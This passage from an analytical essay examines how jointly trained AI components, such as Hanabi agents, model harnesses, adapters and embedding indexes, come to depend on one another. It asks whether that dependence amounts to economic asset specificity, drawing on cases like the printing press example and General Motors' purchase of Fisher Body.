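| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 |

Most cars were far away, where the improved network was less accurate. The pedestrian test counted only people within 20 metres, where the improved network was more accurate, but one detector still scored seven points lower. That detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes had probably become noisier. When Wu and colleagues trained it on nearby pedestrians only, the improved network gave the better result, 34.2 against 30.5.

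These losses arose because the upstream model's test measured something other than what the detectors needed. They are not co-adaptation, because the models were trained separately. A buyer can have the same problem when a supplier announces a model with better benchmark scores.

Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) describe similar problems from their experience at Google in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They call this entanglement, or "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If an input has been badly calibrated for a long time, the model that uses it has probably adapted to the error, and an unannounced correction will make its predictions worse. Some teams build a small model to correct another model's output, then another to correct that one. Such a chain can reach a deadlock in which improving any single part makes the whole system worse.

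Engineers can protect themselves by keeping a frozen copy of the old input until they have tested the new one, though the copy goes out of date and someone has to maintain it. Sculley and colleagues give no measurements, so their account doesn't show how common or large these problems are. In most of their cases only the downstream model has adapted, and dependence can be much stronger when both sides adapt.

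### Private conventions between partners

The clearest evidence that models adapt to each other through a public interface comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and can use a limited number of hints to tell a partner which cards have a certain colour or number. All moves are public, and the rules fix what each one does.

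Researchers usually train agents for such games by self-play, in which the agent plays with itself. To test whether an agent can work with others, they use cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) used cross-play to test SAD, a strong reinforcement learning method, and three variants of it. The researchers trained 12 agents with each method, using four network designs and three random seeds.

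| Training method | Score with its own partner | Score with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The ordinary SAD agents all played very well with their own partners but lost nearly 90% of their score with a new one, because they had developed private conventions. For example, one agent gave a hint about the fifth colour to signal discarding the first card, while another read the same hint as a signal to play the second card.

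Other-Play removes some of these conventions by changing the training objective. The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, much like the hidden units in a layer. If π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies, J is their expected score and φ is a random relabelling of the colours, Other-Play maximises the average of

J(π₁, φ(π₂))

over all relabellings. A convention tied to one particular colour now fails in most training games, so the agents learn strategies that don't need it.

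A simpler game shows how much agents can lose when they play with a stranger. Two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine and score 1 with their own partner, but two separately trained agents rarely choose the same one. Strangers who pick at random among the nine score 1/9 on average. Other-Play agents choose the tenth lever and score 0.9 with each other.

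In Hanabi, Other-Play barely reduced the agent's performance with its own partner, but someone has to specify in advance which labels are interchangeable. It also leaves some conventions intact. One agent used a hint about any colour to mean "play the fifth card", and relabelling the colours doesn't change that convention.

Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play with two of the agents. The players averaged 15.75 with the best Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. That self-play agent had scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in random seed, so its score with those partners was a poor predictor of its score with people.

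A later method nearly eliminated the cross-play loss but reduced performance more. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, Other-Play agents scored 23.98 with copies of themselves and 17.36 in cross-play. Agents trained to play without conventions scored 20.52 and 20.41, respectively. Making agents interchangeable therefore lowered their scores with copies of themselves by about 3.5 points.

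A team's score alone doesn't reveal how much of its improvement would survive a change of partner. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) separates the causes by testing four combinations. Let J₀₀ be the score of an agent and a partner before training, J₁₀ the score when only the agent is the trained version, J₀₁ the score when only the partner is, and J₁₁ the score when both are. The team's improvement is then

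J₁₁ − J₀₀ = (J₁₀ − J₀₀) + (J₀₁ − J₀₀) + (J₁₁ − J₁₀ − J₀₁ + J₀₀).

The last term is the part of the improvement that exists only when the two trained versions work together. In one task, an agent's wake sheltered its partner from the wind, and joint training greatly improved the team. But the trained agent did 0.119 worse than before training when paired with the partner's original version, and no better than before with a set of unfamiliar partners. Nearly all the improvement came from the partner or from the pairing.

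### Language models trained as a team

Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models together. In *Stronger-MAS* (2025), two small Qwen3 models had to plan a path across a grid. One used software tools, and the other checked the results and chose the moves. The untrained model alone solved 5% of the problems. Two models trained separately solved 11.0% and 14.5% on their own, and 16% as a team. Two models trained together solved 96%, but only 6% when they swapped jobs.

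These figures are less relevant to trade than they seem. The exchange gave each model the other's job, so it shows that the models had specialised, but not that either needed that particular partner. A single model trained to do both jobs also solved 96%, so the specialisation was not necessary. The models trained alone had no practice working with a partner, which could explain much of their low score. A proper cross-play test would pair models from two separate joint training runs and keep each in its usual job.

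*TeamTR* (2026) describes an experiment that more closely resembles buying a replacement model. Three Qwen2.5 models trained together for 20 rounds, and then a newer model with 8 billion weights replaced the smallest, which had 1.5 billion. The team's score on a set of competition mathematics problems immediately fell by 18%, then gradually recovered as training continued. Lower ability is unlikely to explain the drop, because the replacement was much larger. Some of the drop may have come from a mismatch in message format.

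Aligning the new model on only 500 sample contexts from the team's own work before it joined removed most of the drop. With the same amount of further training, the team with the aligned model ended well ahead of both the unaligned team and a team retrained from scratch. Swapping the model therefore caused a substantial loss, but there was no sign of a lasting one.

Language models that have not trained together seem to have no such problem. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) put one Grok 3 Mini into Hanabi teams otherwise made up of o4-mini. Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 in teams of its own kind and o4-mini averaged 11.3. The mixed teams scored in between, as ordinary differences in ability would produce. This evidence is preliminary and comes from a single pairing. Both models also played far worse than the specialised agents, so they may have had few conventions for a new partner to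 disrupt.

Joint training also requires the models' owners to agree to it, and in a market they may not. *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026) points out that joint training assumes a fixed team, whereas the agents on a network often belong to different owners.

### Models and the software around them

A model that does long tasks usually runs inside a harness, the software that gives it instructions, lets it use tools, returns the results and shortens the conversation when it grows too long. The model may well become dependent on its harness, because it can adapt to one set of tools and prompts.

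For general-purpose models, the dependence is mostly small. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models in three popular coding harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent) on 45 hard programming tasks. Replacing the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same setup. Replacing the model changed 26%.

Some pairings of model and harness did matter. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B's solve rate was 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, probably because OpenCode did not let the model continue when a reply exceeded the length limit. On the 45 hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's solve rate was 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. For one model, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in solved tasks.

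The developer's report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), claims that the model's skills carry over between harnesses and attributes this to the variety of tools and formats in its training data. Liu and Han's results largely support the first claim. On the 445 tasks, they rule out, with 90% confidence, a difference of more than 3.2 points between the model's scores on any two of the three harnesses.

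Training a model for a single harness can have a much larger effect. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) compares a small coding model before and after training for a harness called SWE-agent. The task was to write a missing piece of a large program. Without the harness, the model's score fell from 52.9 to 5.9 after training. Inside the harness, it rose from 0 to 24.5, which was still below the original model's score without the harness. In the formula for teams, with the harness as the partner, the term for the pairing is 24.5 − 5.9 − 0 + 52.9, or about 72 points.

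Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested four models fine-tuned for coding and their base models. They attribute the fine-tuned models' uneven results across harnesses to training, because the base models' scores varied by fewer points. But a harness that works badly with a base model will probably also work badly with models fine-tuned from it. Subtracting the base model's score from the fine-tuned model's score in the same harness more fairly measures what training added.

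| Fine-tuned model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lego (trained in OpenHands) | +23.6 | +21.0 | −10.0 | +29.6 |
| Nebius (trained in OpenHands) | +24.5 | +19.2 | +8.2 | +6.4 |
| SERA | +25.2 | +10.2 | +17.4 | +18.4 |
| Nex-N1 (trained on several formats) | +21.5 | +27.6 | +7.8 | +7.6 |

Fine-tuning improved SWE-Lego more in an unfamiliar harness than in the one it was trained in. It raised the score from 29.0% to 52.6% in OpenHands, the training harness, and from 8.0% to 37.6% in mini-SWE-agent. The lower score in mini-SWE-agent is therefore not clear evidence that training made the model dependent on OpenHands. The fine-tuned model beat its base in 15 of the 16 cases. The exception was SWE-Lego in OpenCode, which could not read the format of SWE-Lego's commands. A small translation program might fix that, much as a stitching layer repairs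 a difference in code.

Still, the gains from training in OpenHands were often much smaller in other harnesses, and Nex-N1's varied training did not prevent large differences between them. Thangarajah and colleagues then fine-tuned another model on 576 successful runs from Claude Code. Its score rose by 10.0 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. Most of the gain did not carry over to the other two harnesses, although the paper describes the result as a skill that transfers. The gain did persist in a newer release of Claude Code.

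Developers have also begun to adapt the model and the harness together. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) describes a method that revises the tools during reinforcement learning as the model changes. Removing those tools afterwards lowered scores by up to 7.7 points. The model kept the benefit of written advice it had received during training even after that advice was removed, so it had absorbed the advice but still relied on the tools.

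*CoTrace* (2026) reports a case in which such training made the model worse in an outside harness. The base model solved 34.7% of a set of programming tasks in mini-SWE-agent, and a version trained on example runs solved only 24.7%. In the harness developed alongside it, the trained version solved 35.0%. Much of its improvement over mini-SWE-agent came from having fewer runs that ended without a proposed fix, 64 instead of 155.

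*JoMoHa* (2026) adds that a mismatched harness can distort the experience a model learns from. An early mismatch could therefore make later training less effective.

A harness improved while the model stays fixed transfers more easily to other models. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) describes an automatic process that revised a harness for GPT-5.4 and raised the model's score on 89 computer tasks by 7.3 points. The same harness, unchanged, raised the scores of three other models and two other settings of GPT-5.4 by between 2.3 and 10.1 points. The other models gained more than the other settings did. A buyer who has invested in a good harness may therefore keep much of its value when changing models, as long as the harness and the old model weren't trained together.

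### Passing activations instead of text

Text conveys little of a model's internal state. For each word, the sending model reduces thousands of activations to one choice from its vocabulary, and the receiving model has to build its own representation of the message from the words. Some experimental systems pass internal data directly instead. The sender may pass the activations of one layer, which the receiver's later layers then process, or it may pass its cache, the keys and values that a transformer stores so it can process new words without reprocessing the earlier text.

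The receiver then does not have to read the message. It may also gain information that is not in the words, such as how close the sender came to giving a different answer.

But a receiver can use a cache only if its queries are compatible with the sender's keys. Copies of the same model meet this condition, but separately trained models usually don't. They may also differ in the number of layers and the length of the keys, so developers have to train a converter for each pair or agree on a common format. Even models with the same format may not be fully compatible, as Zhou's pairs of base and instruction-tuned models showed.

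A supplier that shares its cache would also have to expose internal data that a text service keeps private. A cache holds far more detail than the embeddings that Jha and colleagues turned back into text. Two firms that exchange caches to save time would therefore take on the work of adaptation and a secrecy problem, both of which they could avoid by exchanging text.

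## Does this dependence count as asset specificity in the economist's sense?

The experiments so far measure dependence in points of accuracy or prediction loss, whereas economists measure specificity in money, by comparing what an asset is worth where it is with what it would be worth elsewhere.

### The printing press

The standard example comes from *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978). The owner of a printing press rents it to a publisher for $5,500 a day. The owner breaks even, because running the press costs $1,500 a day and its purchase price, spread over its life, comes to $4,000 a day. Once installed, the press would be worth only $1,000 a day if moved elsewhere.

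The quasi-rent is what the press earns beyond its running costs and its value elsewhere, or $5,500 − $1,500 − $1,000 = $3,000 a day. The owner needs this money to recover the purchase price, even though it looks like a surplus once the press is in place.

A second publisher would pay up to $3,500 a day to use the press where it stands, so the first publisher can't push the rent below that. The appropriable part of the quasi-rent is therefore $5,500 − $3,500 = $2,000 a day. Without the second publisher, the whole $3,000 quasi-rent would be at risk. The first publisher is also exposed, because a newspaper with no other press nearby would lose heavily if the owner withdrew this one. These sums matter if one side may exploit the other's dependence, as the theory assumes.

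### Kinds of specificity

Williamson lists six forms of specificity. The AI examples in the table are illustrations.

| Form | Example from industry | Possible counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Site | A power station built beside a coal mine | A data centre built beside one customer's archive |
| Physical | A die cut for one model of car | A projector fitted to one encoder and one language model |
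| Human | Skills that staff learn by working with one partner | Engineers' knowledge of one model's quirks |
| Dedicated | Factories built to supply one large customer | Processors bought to serve one large customer |
| Brand name | A dealer's advertising for one make of car | A product advertised under a supplier's model name |
| Temporal | A press that must print tonight's newspaper | A live service that cannot stop while engineers replace a model |

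Timing can make the same machine specific to one customer but not to another. Klein and colleagues point out that book publishers plan further ahead than newspapers and can use presses anywhere in the United States, so no press is specialised to one book publisher.

Of the six types, physical specificity is the closest match for a jointly trained component, but the dependence develops more like human specificity. Williamson notes that some specificity grows during a contract as people learn by doing, so a buyer who could choose among many bidders at the start may have few left at renewal. Similarly, a developer may be able to choose among dozens of encoders before joint training, but afterwards only one of them fits the language model.

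A closer technical description is "synergistic specificity", a term from the management scholar Melissa Schilling's 2000 work on modular systems. Bouncken, Teichert and Koch, in *Management of Alliances in Dynamic Industries*, describe it as the degree to which a system works better because its components are inseparably fitted to one another. The drawback is that those components are hard to recombine. One of the encoders that Yue and colleagues trained with a stand-in for Llama fits this description well. It did better with the stand-in than an encoder trained directly with Llama did in Llama, but it failed when they moved it to Llama.

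However, synergistic specificity is a relation between parts, while the economic argument depends on a relation between owners. Peter Klein's *Plasticity and Asset Specificity* (2007) distinguishes "use specificity" from "user specificity" with the example of a machine that can make only one kind of screw. If many customers want that screw, the machine's value doesn't depend on any one of them. Klein adds that the value can also depend on a supplier, so "partner specificity" would be a more exact term than "user specificity".

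Co-adaptation by itself gives a component use specificity. If thousands of companies run the same language model, an encoder that works only with that model is not specific to one customer. The encoder becomes specific in the sense that matters for trade when one other firm controls the model.

The degree of specificity is also partly a choice. Williamson notes that a firm can redesign a product to make it less specific, at some loss of performance. The training methods for interchangeable components similarly reduce specificity at some loss of accuracy.

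### Putting a swap loss into money

Consider a component that can serve only one user at a time, such as an encoder built into a single piece of hardware. Let V be its value in money over its remaining life. The amount that depends on the present relationship is

Q = V(present use) − max[V(next use, unadapted), V(next use, adapted) − adaptation cost].

The "max" is there because the owner would either sell the component to the next user as it is or adapt it first, whichever is better.

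Suppose, with invented numbers, that the component is worth 100 in its present use. In its next use, it would be worth 5 without adaptation, or 90 after an adaptation that costs 4. Adapting leaves 86, which is more than 5, so Q is 100 − 86 = 14. If nobody could adapt the component, Q would be 95. Measuring only the swap loss, which is also 95, would therefore overstate the specificity almost sevenfold.

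When adaptation is worthwhile, Q is the residual loss, measured in money, plus the adaptation cost, here 10 + 4. The stitching experiments give some idea of both, but mostly in accuracy and processor-hours rather than money. The monetary value of accuracy depends on the product. Losing two points of accuracy may not matter in an app that sorts holiday photographs, but could make a medical product unsaleable.

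Co-adaptation may not explain all of the 14. In the printing example, the press would presumably work well for the second publisher, who had less use for it. To find the part due to co-adaptation, one would calculate Q for a similar component that had never trained with its present partner and subtract that from 14. If that component had a Q of 6, co-adaptation would account for the other 8.

### What copying changes

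The formula compares one use with another because the press cannot print for both publishers at once. When the first leaves, the owner can rent the press to the second. But a supplier can run copies of a network's weights for both customers at the same time. If one customer leaves, that frees some processors for other work, but it doesn't free any weights to sell to somebody else.

With the same invented numbers, the supplier earns 100 from the first customer and 86 from the second after paying for adaptation, or 186 in total. If the first customer leaves, the supplier still earns 86. It loses 100, not 14, because the second customer was paying anyway.

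Not all of this 100 should count as a specific investment, because the supplier of a completely general encoder, or of any other software, would also lose the full payment when a customer left. The test is whether dealing with this customer has made the supplier willing to accept a lower price than before.

Suppose the supplier spent 20 on joint training with the first customer's language model. Beforehand, it would have refused any price below 20, leaving aside the cost of running the encoder. Afterwards, any payment above zero is better than losing the customer, so the amount at risk is the 20 it sank into joint training. Similarly, the press owner needed $5,500 a day before buying the press but would accept $3,500 after installing it.

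If other customers use the same language model, the supplier can sell them the fitted version too. Their payments then help recover the 20 even if the first customer leaves.

Suppliers may also avoid such spending altogether. *Asset Specificity* (2025) cites Intel's 2005 decision not to invest in chips for the future iPhone as an example consistent with a fear that specific investments might not pay off.

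The customer can remove the supplier's risk by paying for the joint training. General Motors did something similar when Fisher Body made its car bodies. The dies were highly specific to General Motors, but Benjamin Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, points out that General Motors bought and owned them. Fisher Body's risk came from the large expansion of its factories in 1919, which it could not have switched immediately and without cost to making bodies for other carmakers.

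The original formula still works for the buyer, because the buyer's system normally has room for only one encoder in a given role. Suppose now that the system is worth 100 with the present encoder. With a rival's encoder, it is worth 5 at first and 90 after an adaptation that costs 4. If the rival charges the same price, the present supplier can raise its price by up to 14 before the buyer would gain by switching.

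Joint training with the rival's encoder may be a better option for the buyer than a light repair. If it costs 12 and restores the full value of 100, the present supplier can raise its price by at most 12. In general, if a comparable encoder is available and the buyer can wait, the buyer's exposure cannot exceed the cost of building an equally good fit from scratch. That cost includes training, adapters, re-encoded data and new tests.

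The buyer's original spending on the fit doesn't affect this calculation. If the first fit cost 30 and a new one now costs 12, the exposure is 12.

Buyers can reduce the exposure in advance, but this also costs money. Klein and colleagues expect a publisher who fears being trapped to pay for standby presses that would not otherwise be worthwhile. A company that uses AI could likewise keep a second model connected and tested.

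### A frozen public encoder

Suppose a developer downloads an encoder with published weights, keeps it frozen and trains a projector to connect it to a language model. The projector may be useless with any other encoder. But if the licence is permanent, the encoder's maker cannot withdraw the developer's copy or charge more for it. Changing encoders would still cost money, so the developer may put off an upgrade, but no other firm can profit from the delay.

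The maker isn't exposed either. Google spent a great deal on training SigLIP 2. That investment is sunk, but it isn't specific, because its value doesn't depend on any particular user.

### An adapter for one base model

An adapter is a small add-on that changes the behavior of an existing model, called the base model. A common type adds a correction Δ to a table of weights W, so that a layer computes (W + Δ)x instead of Wx. To save space, developers often build Δ from two thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million weights, but a Δ built from two 4,096 by 16 matrices needs only about 131,000.

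Training fits Δ to W and to the representation x. Suppose that a second base model does the same calculation in a different code. Its representation is Mx, where M is an invertible matrix, and its weights are MWM⁻¹. The original Δ would usually fail there, but MΔM⁻¹ would work, because

(MWM⁻¹ + MΔM⁻¹)Mx = M(W + Δ)x.

An engineer who knows M can therefore convert the adapter without retraining it. But real base models also differ in what they compute, as Zhou's pairs did, so no such M exists. The owner then has to train a new adapter or accept a residual loss.

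This technical dependence can be just as strong for a public base model as for a closed one, but the economic consequences differ. An adapter for a public model is like the screw machine, since its owner can offer it to everyone who runs that model. An adapter for a closed model works only as long as the supplier keeps the model available. Its owner can't take it to another supplier, whereas a carmaker that owns its dies can at least try to take them to another body maker.

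Even so, the customer may not lose much. The examples used to train the adapter remain useful, and collecting them may have cost far more than the training. The specific part of the investment is the cost of retraining and retesting, plus any performance the new base model cannot match.

### An embedding index

A company that stores millions of documents as embeddings can copy them freely, but it needs the model that produced them, or a converter, for every new query. If the model is closed and its supplier withdraws it, the index is of little use until the company finds a converter or encodes the documents again with another model.

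The company still has the documents, so the computing cost is at most the cost of encoding them again. Ten million documents of 500 tokens each contain 5 billion tokens, which would cost $500 to encode at an invented price of 10 cents per million tokens. Checking that search still works could easily cost more in staff time. Encoding 10 billion documents would cost $500,000, which would make the adapters and gradual re-encoding tested by Byun and by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues much more attractive.

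Only the buyer has made a specific investment. The supplier has done nothing special for the buyer and can keep selling the same model to others. The buyer's dependence also grows as it adds documents, even if the contract never changes.

### Two closed models trained together

Two firms that keep their weights secret could agree to train an encoder and a language model together. This hypothetical case is the closest to the classic problem of asset specificity, because each firm pays to fit its model to the other's, and that fit is useful only with that partner. If one firm left, a third company couldn't replace it by buying a copy of its model.

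But each firm can keep a copy of its model from before the joint training and go on selling it. If the firms split, each would lose the advantage of the joint system over the best system it could build with another partner, after paying for the new joint training. If new partners can reach nearly the same performance after a short period of training, that advantage may be modest even though the original joint training was expensive.

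The firms would also keep what they had learned about training. In *The asset specificity dilemma and emergence of general purpose technologies*, Harada (2026) presents a mathematical model of investment. The model assumes that once a firm has built up enough specific capital, the know-how in it becomes useful elsewhere, for example through licensing, though the physical asset may remain specific to one partner. This assumption seems plausible for joint training, because a recipe for choosing data or training a stitching layer could work with a new partner even when the resulting weights don't.

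### Complementarity, market power and switching costs

Two components are complements if they are worth more together than separately:

V(A, B) > V(A) + V(B).

Specificity depends on how much larger V(A, B) is than V(A, B′) after allowing for adaptation, where B′ is the best available replacement for B. Nuts and bolts are useful together, but their specificity is low because a buyer can replace either with a standard part.

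The stitched version of GLM-5.2 answered questions about pictures better with the encoder from Kimi K2.6 than without the images, which shows that an encoder is useful to the language model. To show that this encoder is specific to the language model, Lee and colleagues would have needed to connect another good encoder and find that it did worse after similar training.

Market power can also exist without specificity. A company with the only model that can do a certain job can charge a high price to customers who have invested nothing in using it. Klein and colleagues call the extra income a monopoly rent if barriers to competition cause it. An asset can earn a monopoly rent even if moving it to another user would cost nothing. An installed press, on the other hand, can earn a quasi-rent in a market that anyone may enter. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether customers could switch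 at once and at no cost if an equally good, cheaper rival appeared. If they could, the high price came from market power alone. If they would still have to rebuild adapters and indexes, there was some specificity as well.

Switching costs overlap with specificity more than the other two do. *Asset Specificity* notes that makers of mobile devices choose antennas for how they work in a particular configuration, and that owners learn things that are partly specific to one brand. These investments lose value when the buyer changes supplier, so they are specific and also create a switching cost. A cancellation fee is a switching cost too, but it comes from the contract rather than from a loss in an asset's value.

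When a company buys text answers from a general-purpose model, most of the cost of leaving probably comes from its prompts, tests and staff habits. These are specific investments, though often small ones. They can arise without any co-adaptation between networks, so using them as evidence that joint training makes AI hard to trade would be misleading.

### Cheaper repairs and more frequent updates

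Cheaper computing and better methods, such as Dar's simpler alternative to vec2vec, reduce the cost of building a new fit, so a buyer stands to lose less. Staff time may not fall as quickly, particularly where somebody has to check a new system before the public uses it.

However, buyers must pay for adaptation again when a new version of a model comes out. In the invented example, one adaptation costs 4. If each adaptation cost 1 but updates came four times as often, the total cost would be the same.

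An update can reduce a buyer's dependence on its present supplier even when it adds to the buyer's expenses, because staying then costs money too. Suppose the supplier replaces its encoder and the buyer must spend 3 to keep the system working as before. Leaving still costs 14, so the supplier's advantage falls from 14 to 11. If the update breaks the fit completely, and full joint training costs 12 with either the new version or a rival's encoder, neither supplier has an advantage until the buyer has paid to train with one of them.

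A supplier that keeps new versions compatible with old ones saves its customers work and gives them a reason to stay. Embedding models built on BERT remained compatible after further training, even though they were trained separately, which suggests that a family of models can have this advantage without anyone planning it.

For small adapters and most indexes, falling costs probably matter more than frequent updates, because the buyer can keep the training examples and documents and repeat the work with another model. This is less certain for large joint training runs, such as Alibaba's for Qwen3-VL. If developers respond to cheaper computing by training on more data, the cost of refitting the components may not fall.

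## Does it push AI capabilities into a single model or a single firm?

If specificity exposes one firm to another, as it did the owner of the printing press, firms should tend to make the inputs that tie them to a single partner and buy the rest. Economists have tested this prediction mainly in manufacturing, especially on car parts. Their results cover only ownership integration, and the evidence on technical integration comes from AI experiments.

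### Tests on car parts

Monteverde and Teece (1982), in *Supplier Switching Costs and Vertical Integration in the Automobile Industry*, studied which components General Motors and Ford made themselves. They focused on the know-how that a supplier gains, at the carmaker's expense, by helping to develop a part. The carmaker can't easily transfer that know-how to another supplier, so switching is costly and the first supplier can exploit this.

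They used a probit model to estimate how each characteristic of a part changes the probability that the carmaker produces it in-house. The probability rose with the engineering effort that went into designing the part and was higher for parts specific to one carmaker. Both effects were statistically significant.

Many similar studies followed. Lafontaine and Slade (2007) reviewed them by type of specificity in *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries*. The table shows counts of the results they list, where a "clear" effect is one that was significant at the 5% level.

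| Type of specificity | Results | Clearly more integration | Clearly less | No clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Human | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Dedicated | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Site | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Temporal | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| General measures | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Lafontaine and Slade call the weight of the evidence overwhelming. The one clear exception concerned footwear makers and their retailers rather than their suppliers. Still, the table contains less independent evidence than it seems to, because several studies appear in more than one row. Most researchers also had to measure specificity by inspecting the parts or asking managers. Engineering effort is a sign of complexity as well as specificity, and complex parts are hard to write contracts for even when many suppliers could make them.

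Whether a carmaker owns its suppliers may depend more on the carmaker than on the part. Helper and Munasib (2022), in *Economies of Scope and Relational Contracts*, point out that the most significant variable in Monteverde and Teece's test was whether the buyer was General Motors or Ford. They also examined the components that American and Japanese carmakers imported into the United States between 1997 and 2015. Being Japanese had 16 times as much effect on a carmaker's ownership of its suppliers as a one-standard-deviation difference in the part's research intensity.

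Research intensity is a crude measure of specificity, so this comparison may understate the importance of the part. But Toyota keeps long relationships with almost all its suppliers, including those that make simple metal stampings. Helper and Munasib think this policy works partly because suppliers trust a company's promises more when it treats them all the same way. Two AI developers with equally co-adapted components could likewise differ on whether to own them.

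### The dispute over Fisher Body

Economists still disagree about the best-known case, General Motors' purchase of Fisher Body. General Motors bought 60% of the company in 1919 and the rest in 1926. According to Klein, Crawford and Alchian, it bought the rest because a sharp rise in demand for closed car bodies had left it paying too much under a ten-year contract, and because Fisher Body refused to build its factories next to General Motors' own.

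Ronald Coase, whose 1937 article founded the economic theory of the firm, rejected this account in 2000. General Motors had held a majority of Fisher Body's shares since 1919, and Coase found that Fisher Body had built factories close to those of General Motors. Robert Freeland went further in the same year, arguing that full ownership made General Motors more vulnerable because it now depended on the Fisher brothers as managers. Benjamin Klein has continued to defend a version of the original explanation.

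In *Explaining Vertical Integration*, Langlois and Robertson conclude from the whole history of the American car industry that no single theory fits all the facts. If any general theory does, they think it concerns the costs of coordinating change rather than asset specificity.

Freeland's point would also apply to buying an AI laboratory. The buyer would get the weights, but the researchers who know how to retrain them could still leave or ask for more money.

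### Why ownership affects investment

Property-rights theory, which Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed in the 1980s and 1990s, treats ownership of an asset as the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open. The owner keeps control of the asset if the two sides stop working together, so a merger gives the side that becomes the owner more reason to invest beforehand and the other side less.

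Lafontaine and Slade set out a simple version. Each side chooses an amount of investment, i, at a cost of ½i². The two sides then bargain, and each gets its fallback plus half of the gains from reaching a deal. Each side therefore invests

i = ½(g + w),

where g is what one more unit of its investment adds to the value of the joint system, and w is what it adds to that side's own fallback. Investing g would be best for the two sides together, so each invests too little when w is smaller than g.

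Suppose g is 10 for both an encoder supplier and a language-model developer, while w is 6 for whichever firm owns the encoder and 2 for the other. The owner then invests 8 and the other firm invests 6. After subtracting costs, these investments are worth 48 and 42, so the total is 90 whichever firm owns the encoder.

Suppose the supplier's work becomes twice as valuable to this partnership, so that its g is 20, but no more valuable anywhere else. This makes the supplier's investment more specific, so transaction cost economics would predict a merger. But in this model, the total is 217.5 if the supplier keeps the encoder and only 207.5 if the developer buys it, because the supplier's investment now matters most. *Asset Specificity and Vertical Integration* likewise shows that high specificity can favour separate firms when they have outside options and make several kinds of investment.

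Hart and Moore argued in 1990 for putting complementary assets under one owner. If an encoder and a language model are useless without each other, owning only the encoder gives the supplier no real fallback. Selling the encoder to the developer would not weaken the supplier's incentive to invest, but it would give the developer a complete system to fall back on. Joint ownership by two firms that can each veto the system's use would be worse, since neither could use it alone.

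This is the best argument for common ownership of strongly co-adapted components, but it assumes that the components are useless without each other. The encoder from Kimi K2.6 worked well enough with GLM-5.2 after Lee and colleagues trained a stitching layer.

The argument also assumes that only one side can keep the asset. Model weights can be copied, so each firm could keep a licensed copy of the jointly trained pair. In the first example, if a copy gave each firm the owner's fallback of 6, both would invest 8 and the total would be 96, more than under either pattern of ownership. The gain would be smaller if the firms then used their copies to compete for the same customers. Preventing that competition would give them a reason to merge, but one separate from the cost of a poor fit.

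### One network or connected parts

A natively multimodal model learns from text and pictures in one system from the start. The alternative is to freeze a trained image encoder and a trained language model and train only a connector between them. Which is better depends a good deal on whether one counts the computation used to train those two components, including any done by other firms.

Brown and colleagues found that encoders trained from scratch match pretrained ones, but they counted pretraining as part of the developer's budget. A developer that downloads SigLIP 2 pays nothing for Google's training run, so a pretrained encoder is a somewhat better deal than that result suggests. The result compares pretrained encoders with those trained from scratch and doesn't address whether an encoder should stay frozen.

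Iskandar and colleagues tested freezing and found that a trained connector was competitive with joint training for three-dimensional shapes. In language models, Shi and colleagues' separately trained experts scored slightly higher than a jointly trained model that used the same amount of computation, but lower than one that used twice as much.

So the advantage of joint training is neither large nor consistent when budgets are equal. Where a single network wins, it may be because one capability helps another rather than because its parts fit together better.

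Speech translation shows why the answer can vary with the task. One design uses one network to transcribe speech and a second to translate the transcript. Developers can replace either network without changing the other, and they can train the first on transcribed recordings and the second on translated documents, both of which are easy to find. But the transcript leaves out tone of voice, and the second network has to work with any mistakes the first makes. A single network that translates speech directly can use tone and doesn't depend on a transcript that may be wrong. To train it directly, however, developers need recordings paired with translations, which are scarcer.

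In a driving system made of separate parts, improving one part can make another worse. Better distance estimates, for example, made one of Wu, Guo and colleagues' detectors worse at finding pedestrians. Joint training would have let the distance network learn which errors harmed detection. A team can train the networks jointly only if it has access to both, so it again matters who controls the weights.

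### Does integration come first?

Joint training requires someone who can send gradients through both networks. A firm that owns both can always do this, so common ownership may cause co-adaptation rather than result from it. After joint training, an outsider who sees performance drop sharply when one network is swapped for another could easily conclude that the firm had to own both because they fit so closely.

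The research on car parts has a similar weakness. An in-house workshop has little reason to keep a part compatible with other companies' cars, so a part may become specific to one carmaker because that carmaker makes it. Most of the studies that Lafontaine and Slade reviewed compare parts or firms at one point in time, so they cannot show whether specificity or in-house production came first.

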